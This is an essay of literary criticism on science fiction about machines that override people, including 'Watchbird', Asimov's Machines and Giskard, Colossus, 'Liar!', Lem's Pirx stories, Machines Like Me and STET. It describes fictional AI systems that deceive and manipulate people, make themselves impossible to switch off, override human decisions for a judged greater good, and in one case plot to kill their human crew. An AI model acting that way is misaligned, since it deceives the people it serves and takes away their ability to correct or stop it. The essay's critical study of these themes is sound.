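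There is a good case for the watchbirds. At the meeting where the government approves them, a manufacturer named Gelsen objects to their learning circuits because he thinks it is morally dangerous to let a machine make decisions that belong to people. The government's representative answers that nothing else can stop a murderer before he strikes, and that holding the birds back "on philosophical grounds" would be unfair to the innocent people killed every year. Gelsen, who had also testified that the birds would stop only about seventy per cent of murders without the circuits, has no reply.

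Most murderers give off unusual brain waves and glandular signals, which the birds can detect. The birds have to learn how to find the rest, and each one shares whatever it learns with all the others. Gelsen's chief engineer, Macintyre, recites the definition of murder that guides them, which he considers foolproof: an act of violence by one living organism that breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another.

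The early results are excellent. One bird kills a hired gunman who feels nothing about his work and so gives off no signals. Then the birds attack a slaughterhouse worker, prevent an execution, and knock a farmer off his wagon for whipping his horse. They save a fly from an old man with a rolled newspaper, and the shock kills him. When one plant starts switching birds off, the rest conclude that they are alive too and stop coming in for maintenance. One drives a surgeon away from his patient, who dies. The birds come to count cars as living things and let nobody turn them off, and finally they stop people from ploughing because they count the Earth as living too.

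The University of Sydney's *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley* attributes the disaster to learning combined with literal-mindedness. That's right, though the two come in at different points. The slaughterhouse worker counts as a murderer under Macintyre's original definition, because a cow is a living organism. The birds had left such people alone only because their detectors responded to something narrower, and learning removed that limit. With cars and the Earth, however, the birds do stretch the meaning of "living", and they do so inconsistently. If a watchbird is alive, then it ought to be murder when one kills a rabbit that was eating a lettuce, but no watchbird in the story attacks another.

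Sheckley's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the learning circuits helped. Of every 1,000 murders, birds without the circuits would have stopped about 700 and left 300. The learning birds at first cut violent crime in half and then in half again, which would leave about 250. Later a police captain says that homicide has risen by fifty per cent and is higher than ever. If he is counting from the level before the birds, that makes 1,500, perhaps not including the people the birds have killed or starved. So the circuits saved about 50 more people per 1,000 for a few weeks, and then led to more deaths.

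The birds can't discover this because they measure their success by their own definition of murder. As that definition widens, they see murders everywhere, infer that stunning people hasn't worked, and begin to kill. They disregard famine because it results from inaction, and in this they resemble Nestor 10.

Macintyre explains that everybody took it for granted that they wanted all murder stopped, and says they should have qualified the conditions. Gelsen replies that they would have to know what murder is to do that, and that if they knew, they wouldn't need watchbirds. He is wrong that they wouldn't need watchbirds, because many murderers know exactly what murder is. He is closer to right that they would first have to know what murder is. An executive had promised that the birds would only enforce what honest men had always decided, but honest men disagree about whether the electric chair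 is murder, and some disagree about whether slaughtering animals is.

By this time no one can switch the birds off. They have no central control and will take six months to a year to wear out. The manufacturers rush out a stronger machine, the Hawk, to hunt them down. The Hawk also learns, and it has no restricting circuits or remote control, because those would have slowed the work. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers other kinds of living organism, which it must also kill.

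Seven companies and the government switched on the watchbirds. The companies now say that it was a government project and that the government must take responsibility, while Gelsen tells Macintyre, "It's me. It's everyone." His remorse is sincere but not very useful, because it spreads the blame so widely that Macintyre, who knew the definition by heart and called it foolproof, gets no more than a grocer who was glad of the protection. Gelsen argued against building the Hawks, but his alternative was to let the birds run down by themselves during a famine, which might have killed more people than it saved. When the representative mentioned treason, he helped build the Hawks.

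### Small harms for everybody's good

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, supports the argument for override. By 2052, four enormous computers called the Machines, one for each region of the world, plan the economy. They obey the First Law. According to a summary in Deseret News (2026), they have abolished shortages, waste, famine and even unemployment. People follow their advice because it is good.

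Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, has noticed small errors. World Steel has made 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a food plant at Tientsin has laid off workers. An official in the Eastern Region tells him that waste is still below a tenth of one per cent, but in the Machines' first years it was nearer a thousandth of one per cent, so it may have grown almost a hundredfold. Nobody can check the Machines, because mathematicians designed a brain that helped to design a better one, and so on through ten steps, until no human could follow the result. When Byerley asked a Machine about the steel, it replied that the matter "admits of no explanation".

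According to LitCharts, several of the people connected with the errors belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects they are disobeying instructions, and he wants to outlaw the Society and remove its members from government posts.

Susan Calvin has another theory. The Machines work for all humanity, so for them the First Law forbids harm to humanity. Losing them would harm humanity, so they must protect themselves. They expect disobedience and allow for it, and the errors are deliberate. As Shmoop's *I, Robot Morality and Ethics Quotes* observes, the Machines have to hurt some members of the Society slightly to help everyone. These members lose influential posts but not their living. Calvin thinks the Machines won't explain because the truth would hurt people's pride. Byerley finds this horrible. Calvin suggests it may be wonderful, because from now on only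 the Machines are inevitable and people can avoid every conflict.

Calvin's side has a lot in its favor. Byerley himself describes a history of wars that each seemed unavoidable, the last of them fought in a world with atomic weapons. By comparison, the Machines' victims have suffered some career setbacks. The laid-off workers at Tientsin can get jobs at a new plant in Ceylon, and nobody undergoes brain surgery or loses a violin. The Machines are also gentler than Byerley, who wants to ban the Society and purge its members, while they only reduce the influence of a few. To the complaint that humanity has lost control of its future, Calvin replies that it never had any, because its future always depended on economic forces that nobody understood.

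That last reply is weaker than it sounds, because a slump doesn't ruin people for belonging to an organisation that campaigns against slumps. The Machines single out their political opponents, and they have concluded, as human rulers often have about themselves, that their own survival and the good of humanity require the same thing.

Calvin's theory also fits any steel figures, since she can take correct ones as a sign that the Machines are working and wrong ones as a sign that they are working in secret. A faulty Machine would produce the same evidence, and after ten generations of self-designed brains, nobody can look inside one to check. She may still be correct, since she knows more about robots than anyone alive and the First Law has been reliable. But Byerley is taking the word of one expert, who says in the previous story, "Evidence", that she likes robots considerably better than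 human beings. She also believes that Byerley is a robot. If she is right, one human and one robot settle the question of whether humanity should mind.

No single person seems to have switched the Machines on. U.S. Robots built them, governments came to depend on them, and by 2052 anyone who tried to remove them would have to oppose the planners of the whole economy. Asimov gives the last opinion to Calvin, who is relieved, but then ends the story with the fire in Byerley's study going out.

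### The robot that could not be sure

Thirty-five years later, in *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov gave Calvin's reasoning to two robots who have to act on it. Daneel, once Baley's partner, works out the Zeroth Law, which takes precedence over the First: a robot must not harm humanity or, by inaction, let humanity come to harm. His companion Giskard can read and alter minds, an ability he gained when a child experimented with his brain. Their owner is Gladia, the widow from *The Naked Sun*.

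Two enemies of Earth, Amadiro and Mandamus, plan to make the planet's crust radioactive. Amadiro wants it done quickly and Mandamus slowly, over about 150 years. Giskard disables Amadiro but lets Mandamus start the device. He reasons that people clinging to a crowded Earth will never settle the galaxy, and that a slow poisoning gives them time to leave. Then his brain begins to fail. The First Law forbids what he has just allowed. Only the Zeroth Law could justify it, and only if he has judged humanity's interests correctly, which he can't know. He passes his mental powers to Daneel and shuts down permanently.

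The stalled robot in "Runaround" could measure the danger from the gas, but Giskard has to weigh the certain loss of a home world against a benefit to humanity centuries away, and humanity is an abstraction he can't consult. People do fill the galaxy in Asimov's later history, so Giskard may have guessed right. But the billions on Earth had no say, and Gladia, who could in principle have given her robots orders, took no part in the decision.

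Giskard is also the only machine here with serious doubts about its right to override people, and the doubts destroy him. They are useless as a safeguard because they take effect only after he has acted, though they resemble a conscience. Mandamus, who started the device, has no such doubts, and Giskard makes him forget what happened. Daneel is left with the new law, Giskard's powers and a galaxy to look after, and he seems closer to resigned than relieved.

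### No hand on the switch

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) begins with a government handing its nuclear weapons to a computer, Colossus. Charles Forbin helped to create it to coordinate the defences of the western world, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Jones, D F*. The Soviet Union then announces a similar machine, Guardian. According to the summary from the publisher, Hachette Australia, Forbin begins to worry when Colossus asks to communicate with Guardian, because it shouldn't be able to ask for anything.

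Forbin can't stop Colossus, the defence computer he helped to start. Kirkus Reviews (1967) notes that no human being can touch it, let alone turn it off. The design makes sense for defence, because an enemy could use an off switch too. Sledge had a similar motive when he sealed the Central against politicians who wanted robots for war, while the makers of the Hawks left out remote control to save time. The argument for overriding people's wishes also supports such designs. If people who object to the machine are misjudging their own good, an off switch they can use is a flaw, and a careful engineer will remove it. Nobody can then turn the machine off to find out whether the objectors were right.

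Colossus gets its way by threatening people with missiles, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone that it knows best. The humanoids, by contrast, need free trials, and the Machines need to be right about steel production. Colossus's government gave it control of the missiles voluntarily, so the people in charge bear more of the blame than in any of the other stories. Kirkus calls the side effects unforeseen but also says that Forbin had dreaded them, and if he did, he can't plead ignorance as Sledge could.

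Jones leaves Colossus in command at the end of the book. Speculiction (2026) at first found this so abrupt that it hardly seemed like an ending, then decided that Jones had followed his idea to its logical conclusion. The humans submit because they have to, with no relief and no chance to put things right.

In D. F. Jones's third Colossus novel, as EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy* tells it, Martians are collecting Earth's oxygen. Colossus lets them continue because it has calculated that the Sun will one day swallow the Earth and people will need Mars as a refuge. Colossus and the Martians work out a slower method that doesn't disrupt life on Earth, but only after Forbin dies destroying the collecting machinery. Jones still leaves Colossus as humanity's guardian until people learn enough to guard themselves, so he hasn't rejected protective machines altogether.

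## Fixed rules against compassion

Giskard lets Mandamus poison the Earth for the sake of humanity, which he can't see or talk to, whereas compassion begins with a particular person. Writers who set compassion against a fixed rule can mean several things by the word, and readers who argue about their stories often mean different things by it.

Compassion can be a feeling, such as pity. It can be a judgement that this case is an exception, made by someone who accepts the rule in general. Or it can be a calculation of which choice would cause the least total suffering. A nurse who lets a dying man's daughter stay after visiting hours probably shows all three at once. She is sorry for them, she thinks nobody wrote the rule with a night like this in mind, and she expects that one quiet visitor won't disturb the ward.

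A hangman may pity a prisoner and still pull the lever, and a hospital computer might reduce suffering efficiently while feeling nothing. Pat Cadigan's "AI and the Trolley Problem", a 2018 story about a military AI, raises the question of whether the missing feeling matters if the conduct is correct. In the four works below, too, one kind of compassion often appears without the others.

### The stowaway and the fuel

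In Tom Godwin's *The Cold Equations* (1954), a regulation, not a machine, decides who dies. Barton is flying a small Emergency Dispatch Ship (EDS) alone, carrying serum to six men on the planet Woden who will die of a fever without it. An hour after a large cruiser launched him, a temperature gauge shows that something warm is in the supply closet. The regulation reads, "Any stowaway discovered in an EDS shall be jettisoned immediately following discovery." Barton keeps his hand near his blaster and orders the stowaway out.

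She is Marilyn Cross, eighteen, and she wants to see her brother, who works on Woden, for the first time in ten years. She expects to pay a fine. Barton explains that the ship has barely enough fuel to land with him alone. With her weight it will run out of fuel above the ground and crash, killing them both, and the six men will die without the serum. The cruiser can't come back. Marilyn writes two letters, says goodbye to her brother over the radio and walks into the airlock, and Barton pulls the lever that opens it to space.

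The cruiser's computers calculate how much fuel to give the ship and, later, how long Marilyn can stay aboard. They only do the calculations people request, and it is a man who kills her, under a rule that people wrote.

A calculation of suffering supports the rule, since eight people, including Marilyn, will die if she stays, and only she will die if she goes. Barton and everyone else who hears about her pity her, but their pity cannot save her. The commander's gruff voice softens, and a clerk who wants the time of "execution" for his files turns meek when he learns that she is listening.

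Barton and the commander do make an exception, though. At 17:50 Barton cuts the ship's braking to a tenth of a gravity to save fuel, although regulations forbid pilots to change what the computers have set. The commander overlooks the offence and has the computers calculate how long she can stay aboard at that rate, which is until 19:10. So the regulation required her to die at once, but the fuel allowed her another hour and twenty minutes. About half of that time passes before she takes in what is going to happen, and she spends most of the rest on the letters and on waiting for her brother to reach a radio. The gap between the rule and the physics is easy to miss because Godwin writes as if they were the same thing.

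The exception is also unfair. Barton reflects that if the stowaway had been a man, the body would have been in space within a minute. A man of Marilyn's weight would have used the same amount of fuel, and he too might have had a sibling. Barton bends the rule because she is young, female and unafraid of him. People who distrust discretion worry about this kind of favoritism. Under a fixed rule, a person's appeal makes no difference, although here the man and the girl would only have been treated equally badly.

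### Physics or negligence

Godwin expresses his theme in algebra. An amount of fuel h will land a ship of mass m, but not one of mass m plus x. Marilyn, whose family sees her as a sweet-faced girl, is x under the laws of nature. According to Strange Horizons, David Hartwell held the story up as an icon of "hard" science fiction, the kind that takes physical law seriously.

The story's admirers think it is honest. Being young or meaning well doesn't protect people from nature, and a more conventional adventure story would have had the pilot find a way out at the last minute. In Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight*, Stacey Friedberg argues that Marilyn dies because she is uninformed, not because she deserves it, and that life is often unfair in this way. Godwin offers a parallel in the tornado that wrecked the camp on Woden and destroyed the men's own serum. It would have taken the same path if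 nobody had been there. In his *Afterword* to a collection of Godwin's work, Barry Malzberg thinks the story may outlast science fiction.

For a given journey, the fuel a rocket needs is proportional to the mass it has to land, so a passenger who adds 2 per cent to the mass adds 2 per cent to the fuel needed. Marilyn weighs 110 pounds. Godwin doesn't say what the ship weighs, but if it came to 5,500 pounds with Barton and the serum, she would have added exactly 2 per cent, and a spare 2 per cent of fuel would have been enough to land with her aboard. Physics determines how much extra fuel the ship needs to carry her, but somebody decided how much fuel to load, and allowed no more than a "meager surplus" for bad conditions in the atmosphere.

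In *Cold Equations and Moral Hazard* (2014), the novelist Cory Doctorow attacks the story on this ground. Moral hazard is the economists' term for a rule that encourages people to behave badly. For instance, if factory owners are liable only for pollution they know about, they will avoid finding out about it. Doctorow thinks the story excuses everyone from the executives to the pilot for using a ship with no margin of safety. He adds that if an emergency is never the time to assign blame, the people who caused it have a reason to keep it going. *On Needless Cruelty in SF* (2019) is blunter and suggests "Depraved Negligence" as the operators' motto.

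Doctorow is careless with details. He complains that nobody asks why the explorers had no medicine of their own, when Godwin explains that they had some and lost it. He also passes over Godwin's reason for the thin margin, which is that a cruiser can carry only a limited amount of bulky rocket fuel. Larger reserves might mean fewer missions, and then some other party would go without its serum. That is a respectable defence of the fuel margin. It doesn't cover the other human decisions that Godwin leaves in the background:

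- Godwin mentions no lock or guard on the way to the emergency ships. Marilyn walked in while nobody was looking.
- The sign over the door read "UNAUTHORIZED PERSONNEL KEEP OUT!" and did not mention death.
- Nobody looked in the closet before launch. The gauge stood at zero then, with Marilyn already inside, so it was no substitute for opening the door.
- Apparently nobody warned passengers from Earth, where such a penalty is unthinkable.
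- Somebody drew up a timetable so tight that a cruiser can't turn back for anyone.

The operators have prepared more carefully to kill stowaways than to keep them out. A lock could keep them out, and it weighs very little and uses no fuel. The operators also can't claim to be surprised by stowaways, since they have a paragraph of regulations about them, a gray card for recording them, and armed pilots who know what to do.

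Marilyn bears some blame as well. One reader, commenting on Danny Sichel's essay *A Fresh Look at "Cold Equations"* (winter 2021–22), objects that excusing her denies that she made a choice. She did make one, and she knew she was breaking some regulation, but she knew only enough to deserve the fine she offered to pay.

Readers have also blamed the editor, John W. Campbell. In a letter that Lightspeed quotes, Campbell says he sent one story back six times because Godwin "simply couldn't accept that the girl simply had to die". Joseph Green, who spent five days with Campbell in 1970, said it was three times. Sichel cites another letter, in which Campbell described the story as a "gimmick" on the proposition that human sacrifice is absolutely unacceptable. Malzberg considers the claim that Campbell forced the ending a myth without concrete evidence, and points out that in a 1952 comic a pilot's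 fiancée had already been sent out of a spaceship in much the same circumstances. The letters are some evidence for the claim, but they are Campbell's own account, and he was proud of the result.

No matter who wanted Marilyn to die, the charge that the story is rigged has to rest on what Godwin wrote around her death. Some of Doctorow's readers correctly answer that all authors arrange the situations their characters face. *The cold equations of ethics*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, asks whether philosophers who invent thought experiments have the same duty to avoid moral hazard. The trolley problem's stipulations are at least explicit. Godwin's narrator, however, calls the regulation "a law not of men's choosing", and Barton tells Marilyn that no human in the universe can change what must happen. Godwin's own details contradict these claims about who is responsible. He is honest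 about nature, but much less honest about the role of the people who set the fuel margin and hung the sign.

Sichel defends the story but not its message. He thinks it is a classic because Barton could have prevented the death and failed to. Critics have long looked for 110 pounds of something else to throw out, but Barton never searches the ship. In Don Sakers's reply, "The Cold Solution" (1991), the pilot and the stowaway give up their legs. Godwin gives little sign that he intended Sichel's reading, though it is attractive. Barton says that he did everything he could, Marilyn and the narrator agree, and no one contradicts them. Black Gate's *The Cold Edge of Forever, I* seems closer to the tone of the ending when it compares Marilyn to a child sacrificed to an angry god, with natural law as the god.

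### The robot that told people what they wanted to hear

Barton tells Marilyn the truth because she has too little time for a comforting lie. The robot Herbie, in Asimov's "Liar!" (first published in Astounding, 1941), tells comforting lies instead. Herbie can read minds because something went wrong in his assembly, and experts at United States Robots are trying to find out what. One of them, Susan Calvin, is thirty-eight and in love with a younger colleague, Milton Ashe. Herbie assures her that Ashe loves her too, and that the pretty girl who once visited Ashe was only his cousin. He tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the old director, Lanning, has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him.

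Calvin starts wearing lipstick. Bogert tells Lanning to his face that he is finished. Then Ashe shows Calvin a sketch of a house he hopes to buy and confides that he is going to marry the girl.

When Calvin confronts Herbie, he tells her that she is dreaming, and she finally realizes what he has been doing. Bogert recites the rule that no robot may injure a human being in any way, even under orders. Calvin asks what kind of injury. Herbie can read minds, so he knows about wounded pride and disappointed hopes, and he has tried to avoid causing them by giving each person the answer they wanted.

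Herbie obeys his fixed rule by calculating suffering, but he calculates it badly, counting the pain an answer will cause when he gives it and leaving out the pain that will follow when the listener learns the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the truth would have hurt Calvin by 5 on the first day but hurts her by 10 after days of hope. A robot that counted the later pain too would have told her at once. Herbie compares the 5 with the 0 that a lie would cause that day, so he lies. When she finds out, he makes the same comparison and tells her it's all a dream. He knew the truth throughout, since he could read Ashe's mind as easily as hers.

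Calvin then destroys Herbie. Lanning and Bogert want to know what went wrong in the assembly. Herbie knows, but telling them would hurt them, because they would be humiliated to learn it from a machine, and withholding the answer hurts them too. Calvin advances on him, repeating both halves of the dilemma, until he screams and collapses for good. In "Runaround", Powell ended Speedy's deadlock by appealing to a higher law. That can't work for Herbie, because both sides of his dilemma already fall under the highest law.

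Bogert's version of the law seems to allow the robot to keep quiet, since it forbids injuring people and silence is not obviously an injury. It omits the clause about harm through inaction, which the researchers at Hyper Base later found inconvenient, but Calvin argues as though the clause were there.

Calvin's last word to the ruined robot, Herbie, is "Liar!", although she has just proved that he couldn't help lying. She had more control over her actions than he had over his. When Lanning says that she broke Herbie on purpose, she replies that he deserved it, and Lanning decides that such a robot was worthless anyway. Nobody is held responsible for destroying Herbie, though Calvin admits that three of the world's leading experts in robotics fell into an elementary trap. They had asked a robot that could not bear to hurt them questions to which they badly wanted a particular answer.

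### The commander who gave no order

Another essay in Lightspeed imagines the circus that a lawsuit over Marilyn's death would cause in a modern court, and one of Doctorow's readers suggested that somebody write the story of the inquest. Stanisław Lem's "The Inquest" (1968) takes the form of a hearing, but it concerns another ship and a commander who failed to give an order.

Pirx, a pilot in a series of Lem's stories, agrees to command a test flight to Saturn. Some of his crew are human and others are androids who pass for human, but he does not know which are which. He has to judge whether the androids are fit to fly spaceships. Near Saturn's rings, the ship has trouble with a probe it is supposed to launch, and the ship's pilot, Calder, heads for the gap in the rings. Pirx is responsible for giving the next order, but he says nothing.

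Afterwards Pirx works out that Calder was an android and had arranged the emergency. Calder expected Pirx to order an escape so violent that the acceleration would kill the humans aboard but spare the androids. Calder could then bring the ship home and show how much better androids were at the job. Because Pirx stayed silent, Calder had to act without an order, and the plan failed.

Calder, the android pilot, was relying on the rule that in danger the commander gives orders and the pilot obeys. If Pirx, the commander, had followed it, an investigator would have found that a human gave a fatal order and an android obeyed it. Pirx would have had to answer for a decision that Calder had made.

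When Pirx stayed silent, he didn't know what to do. Reluctance to hurt his crew may have been part of it, but he had calculated nothing and wasn't making an exception to a rule out of compassion. Pirx concludes that a human weakness saved them. If the emergency had been genuine, the same weakness might have killed everybody, and a court would have had good reason to blame him. He had moral luck, and the questions about it at the hearing are fair. The story is a poor argument for hesitating in emergencies and works better as a warning against building a plan, as Calder does, on the assumption that people will follow the manual.

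### The robot that reported a crime

Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me* (2019) is set in an alternative 1982 in which Alan Turing is still alive and computing is far more advanced than it really was. Charlie Friend spends an inheritance on Adam, one of the first twenty-five artificial people on sale. Charlie and his upstairs neighbour Miranda, who soon becomes his girlfriend, each choose half of Adam's personality settings. Adam falls in love with Miranda too.

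Miranda has kept secret how she sent a man named Peter Gorringe to prison. When she was younger, her friend Mariam told her that Gorringe had raped her. Mariam made Miranda promise to tell nobody, and later killed herself. Miranda then slept with Gorringe and accused him of raping her. The court believed her, and he went to prison for a rape that never happened, though he had raped Mariam.

After Gorringe's release, Miranda, Charlie and Adam visit him, and he confesses to what he did to Mariam. Adam gives the police the evidence against Gorringe, along with evidence that Miranda lied in court. She and Charlie hope to adopt Mark, a neglected little boy, and a conviction could prevent it. Charlie destroys Adam with a hammer. Miranda goes to prison, and Mark has to wait in care until the adoption can go ahead.

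Adam has a good case. Courts can't work if witnesses invent crimes for people they believe to be guilty of something else, since the next witness may be wrong. Adam applies the same standard to Miranda as to Gorringe, although he loves her, so nobody can accuse him of lacking feeling. Most readers will want an exception for Miranda, but that is because they have come to know her and have heard about Mariam. Barton had the same kind of reason for giving Marilyn an hour that he would have refused a man. By going to the police, Adam leaves mercy to a judge, who can take Miranda's motive into account when sentencing her.

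The case against Adam begins with Mark, who has lied to nobody. Adam knows about the adoption and reports the perjury anyway. Even someone who agrees that he had to report it can ask why he had to do it then. His principles might have required a report but allowed a delay, as the limited fuel on Barton's ship required a death but allowed an hour's wait. Adam could reply that waiting would mean deceiving the adoption officials, who surely have a right to know about a serious crime. But he doesn't give the people his report will harm a chance to argue, or let Miranda confess first. He has also given away the money he made for Charlie on the markets, again on principle and without asking.

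Adam seems right that Miranda should answer for the perjury, but wrong in how he brought that about. A decent friend with his convictions would have told her what he meant to do and at least tried to reduce the child's suffering. He could have done both without breaking a rule about telling the truth.

It's harder to say where Adam got his rule. Nobody ordered him to report Miranda, so the decision was fully his own. The manufacturer built him, Charlie and Miranda chose his settings with little idea of their effects, and he has been reading and thinking for himself ever since. Miranda may have helped create the conscience that led to her imprisonment, but she could hardly have known it, so her part in causing the outcome doesn't add to her blame.

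Charlie takes Adam's body to Turing, who hopes that what Charlie did with the hammer will one day be a serious crime. Turing believes that Adam was conscious, and he doesn't think that buying a conscious being gives anyone the right to destroy it. He is more forgiving of Adam's conduct. Other machines of the same model have been destroying themselves, apparently because they can't reconcile what they know of good principles with how people live. Turing points out that social life depends on harmless lies, and that nobody knows how to write an algorithm for them. By that account, much of the fault lies with whoever sold the machines before anyone understood this.

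Herbie did, in a sense, have an algorithm for harmless lies, but he could not tell which lies were harmless, and the ones he told hurt Calvin and damaged Bogert's career prospects. Adam has the opposite defect, in that he makes no exception for harmless lies. McEwan's Turing is probably right that the hard part is telling harmless lies from harmful ones, which neither robot can do.

Turing's judgment has no legal force, however, and no court tries Charlie. Charlie also narrates the book, so readers hear about Adam's inflexibility from the man who killed him, who has an interest in making it look unbearable. McEwan lets Turing interrupt this account near the end, but Charlie then goes home to his family.

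### Whether a rule can include mercy

In each of these stories a particular rule was at fault, and a better draft would have helped. Godwin's regulation needs only a change of timing. If it told pilots to eject stowaways at the last safe moment instead of immediately, every stowaway would be entitled to the time that Barton had to steal for Marilyn. Herbie needed to count suffering over a longer period and to have some way of choosing when every option hurts somebody. Adam could have had both a duty to report crimes and a duty to protect any child whom the report would harm.

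There is a more general argument against rules:

1. A written rule picks out cases by features that its author thought to list.
2. How much somebody suffers may depend on features that nobody listed.
3. So however many exceptions the author adds, a person may still turn up whom the rule treats cruelly for no good reason.

The argument looks sound, but it doesn't show that rules can't include mercy, because a rule can give someone the authority to decide cases it doesn't list. The judge who sentences Miranda has this authority. The commander of the cruiser acts as if he has it too when he allows what Barton is doing, though he says he would ordinarily never permit it.

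Discretion can also harm people, such as the man whom Barton would have put out of the airlock within a minute. Requiring people to explain why they grant or refuse exceptions is a partial remedy. The clerk on the cruiser asks for Marilyn's number, name, weight and time of death, but doesn't ask how she got aboard.

Giving discretion to a machine is harder, because someone must first teach it what makes one case different from another. If Turing is right, nobody can yet write that down. The alternative is to let the machine learn it from people, as a ship's computer does from its trainer in Lem's "Ananke", but then it may also learn things that nobody meant to teach.

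## Machines that learn their values from people

A new receptionist at a doctor's surgery spends a month beside an older colleague. She learns how to book appointments and also picks up his habit of keeping patients with foreign accents waiting a little longer, though he never told her to do it and would be hurt to hear that he does. If one of those patients collapses in the waiting room, there will be no rule in the staff handbook that explains the longer wait.

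Machines can acquire learned values, which are priorities that come from data or a trainer rather than a written rule. Walton explains in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) that a model often starts with random weights, the numbers that set how strongly each signal inside it counts. The model processes examples, a program scores its output against a standard, and the weights change to improve the next score. After many rounds, the model does what its makers wanted, at least on similar examples, but its priorities are hard to determine from the weights.

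In "Watchbird", Macintyre could recite the definition of murder that guided the birds, and anyone who heard it could object to it. When a machine has learned its priorities, investigators have no such definition to examine and must infer them from what the machine did. But people still picked the data or the trainer, chose what would earn a good score, and declared the training finished. Walton complains that people describe models as "teaching themselves" when human choices and assumptions shape them throughout.

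### The man who checked everything

In Lem's "Ananke" (1971), the last of the Pirx stories, a giant freighter called the *Ariel* crashes while landing on Mars, killing its crew. The *Ariel* is the first ship of a new class, and two more are already on their way. Pirx sees the crash and serves on the committee that investigates it.

During the landing, the ship's computer had taken on many times more work than it could handle, most of it checks that hardly mattered. This reminds Pirx of a commander named Cornelius. According to Culture.pl's *Tales of Pirx the Pilot*, Pirx once served under Cornelius, a perfectionist who tormented his crews over insignificant details. Cornelius had to stop flying when his superiors learned that he had an obsessive-compulsive personality. He went on to train ships' computers, including the *Ariel*'s, a job that seemed to suit his thoroughness. The story's title,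 "Ananke", is a clue, since the Polish name for his disorder comes from *ananke*, the Greek word for necessity.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a habit could go unnoticed until a landing. Suppose the computer can make 100 checks a second. Open space requires only 20, but a trainer has taught the computer to make three checks where one would do, so it makes 60. It keeps up and looks careful. Landing requires 50 checks a second, which the habit raises to 150. After ten seconds the computer has finished only 1,000 of 1,500 checks. If it takes them in order, it is working on readings more than three seconds old. No single check is a mistake, and a test in open space would have found nothing wrong.

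*Artificial Instinct* (Zebrowski, 2021) retells a case from the neurologist Antonio Damasio that resembles the *Ariel*'s. Damasio offered a patient with brain damage a choice of two dates for an appointment. The patient spent most of half an hour listing reasons for and against each date, including the likely weather. When Damasio told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine. The patient's delay did little harm, but the *Ariel* had nobody to interrupt it in time.

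Pirx's conclusion is plausible, but his evidence is weak. The overload suggests that training had given the computer too many checks, but many careful trainers besides Cornelius would ask for extra checks. Pirx's unpleasant memories of Cornelius also bias him towards blaming him. Simulating landings with several computers would have been a better test. If only those Cornelius trained became overloaded, the fault would lie in his training.

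Instead Pirx sends Cornelius the message "Thou Art the Man" and signs it as a member of the committee investigating the disaster. The words are the title of an Edgar Allan Poe detective story that Pirx knows Cornelius has read. In it, the narrator rigs a murdered man's corpse so that it springs out of a box and seems to speak those words to the killer, who confesses and drops dead. Cornelius accepts responsibility for the crew's deaths and shoots himself.

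The confession appears to prove Pirx right about the cause, but it may be weaker proof than it looks, since Cornelius can't let the smallest error pass and is likely to judge himself harshly. The allusion to Poe is also unfair to him. Poe's killer murdered a friend and framed someone else, whereas Cornelius did a job carefully, by his own standards, and didn't know what he was passing on.

### Whether Cornelius was to blame

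Cornelius helped to cause the crash, and he controlled the exercises he set. Whether he deserves blame depends on what he knew or could have found out. He presumably knew that he was obsessive, because the trait had ended his career as a commander. But he could have known that without realizing that a computer would acquire the trait, and it would have been even harder to foresee that it would matter most during a landing.

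Cornelius might have discovered the problem by asking how much capacity the computer had to spare at its busiest moment, which he could identify as a former commander. His failure to ask is a reason to blame him, just as the mechanic could be blamed for never looking at the brake cable. But the reason is weaker for Cornelius, because the mechanic skipped a check he knew he should make, while Cornelius had a condition that made every check seem necessary. That condition caused the crash and also made it hard for him to notice that anything was wrong.

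The people who appointed him have less of an excuse, because they had reason to ask what the machines would learn from him besides diligence. They apparently regarded his disorder as a qualification. As a commander, Cornelius could make only one crew miserable at a time, and the crew could complain about him. As a trainer, he could pass the same habit to every ship whose computer he prepared, and a computer doesn't complain that its instructor is unreasonable.

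Zebrowski argues that Lem's robot fiction is about human and social failures rather than technical breakdowns. Zebrowski's examples come mostly from Lem's comic fables, but the argument also fits "Ananke" well. Zebrowski also thinks that anyone who builds a humanlike mind should expect humanlike flaws, many of which come from the mind's normal operation. Cornelius's thoroughness, for example, was useful up to a limit that nobody had identified.

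Pirx's accusation leads Cornelius to kill himself, so he can no longer give the committee the explanation he owed it of how he had trained the computer. He was also the person best placed to say what needed changing in others like it. His suicide gives everyone a culprit, which makes it easier not to ask who hired him. In Pirx's defense, two ships were on their way, and his colleagues might not have halted the landings on the basis of a memory. But a message asking Cornelius what he had taught the computer, and telling him why it mattered, would have protected the ships at least as well.

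### Sixteen footnotes

Pirx could write to Cornelius, the one man who did the training. In Sarah Gailey's *STET*, which Fireside Fiction published in 2018, the machine learns from more or less everybody.

The story is written as a single paragraph from a textbook, headed "Autonomous Conscience and Automotive Casualty", with sixteen footnotes and an exchange of comments between its author, Anna, and her editor. Anna answers every change the editor proposes with "stet", a proofreader's term meaning "let it stand".

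The paragraph and its first two footnotes are dry and full of references. The third footnote defines passenger vehicles as those that carry people, including children, and then adds, "Including small children." The sixth cites a newspaper article from May 2042 about a child killed by a self-driving car. By the ninth, Anna has named the child as Ursula, and it is clear that Ursula was her daughter.

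Ursula, a three-year-old who wanted a telescope for her birthday, was looking up at the sky when she fell into the street. The self-driving car, a Toyota Sylph, could have avoided her only by hitting a Carter's Woodpecker, an invented endangered species distinguished from other woodpeckers by a white band on its tail, and it killed Ursula instead. Machine Vision UiB's *STET (Ursula killed by self-driving car)*, an entry in a research database, stresses that the car had correctly recognised a human child. Anna implies this more than she states it, but the reading makes sense because she objects to the value the car placed on Ursula's life, not to its ability to recognise her.

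Anna has spent all nine and a half months of her bereavement leave learning to read the weighted decision matrix, the table of priorities that the makers used as a starting point for the car's AI. According to a fictional memoir that she cites, the matrix compares one human with five, an old human with a young one, and a white human with a brown one. It has no entry for a little girl against a woodpecker, apparently because nobody thought one was needed. Anna doesn't comment on the entry on race, though it shows that writing priorities down doesn't make them decent.

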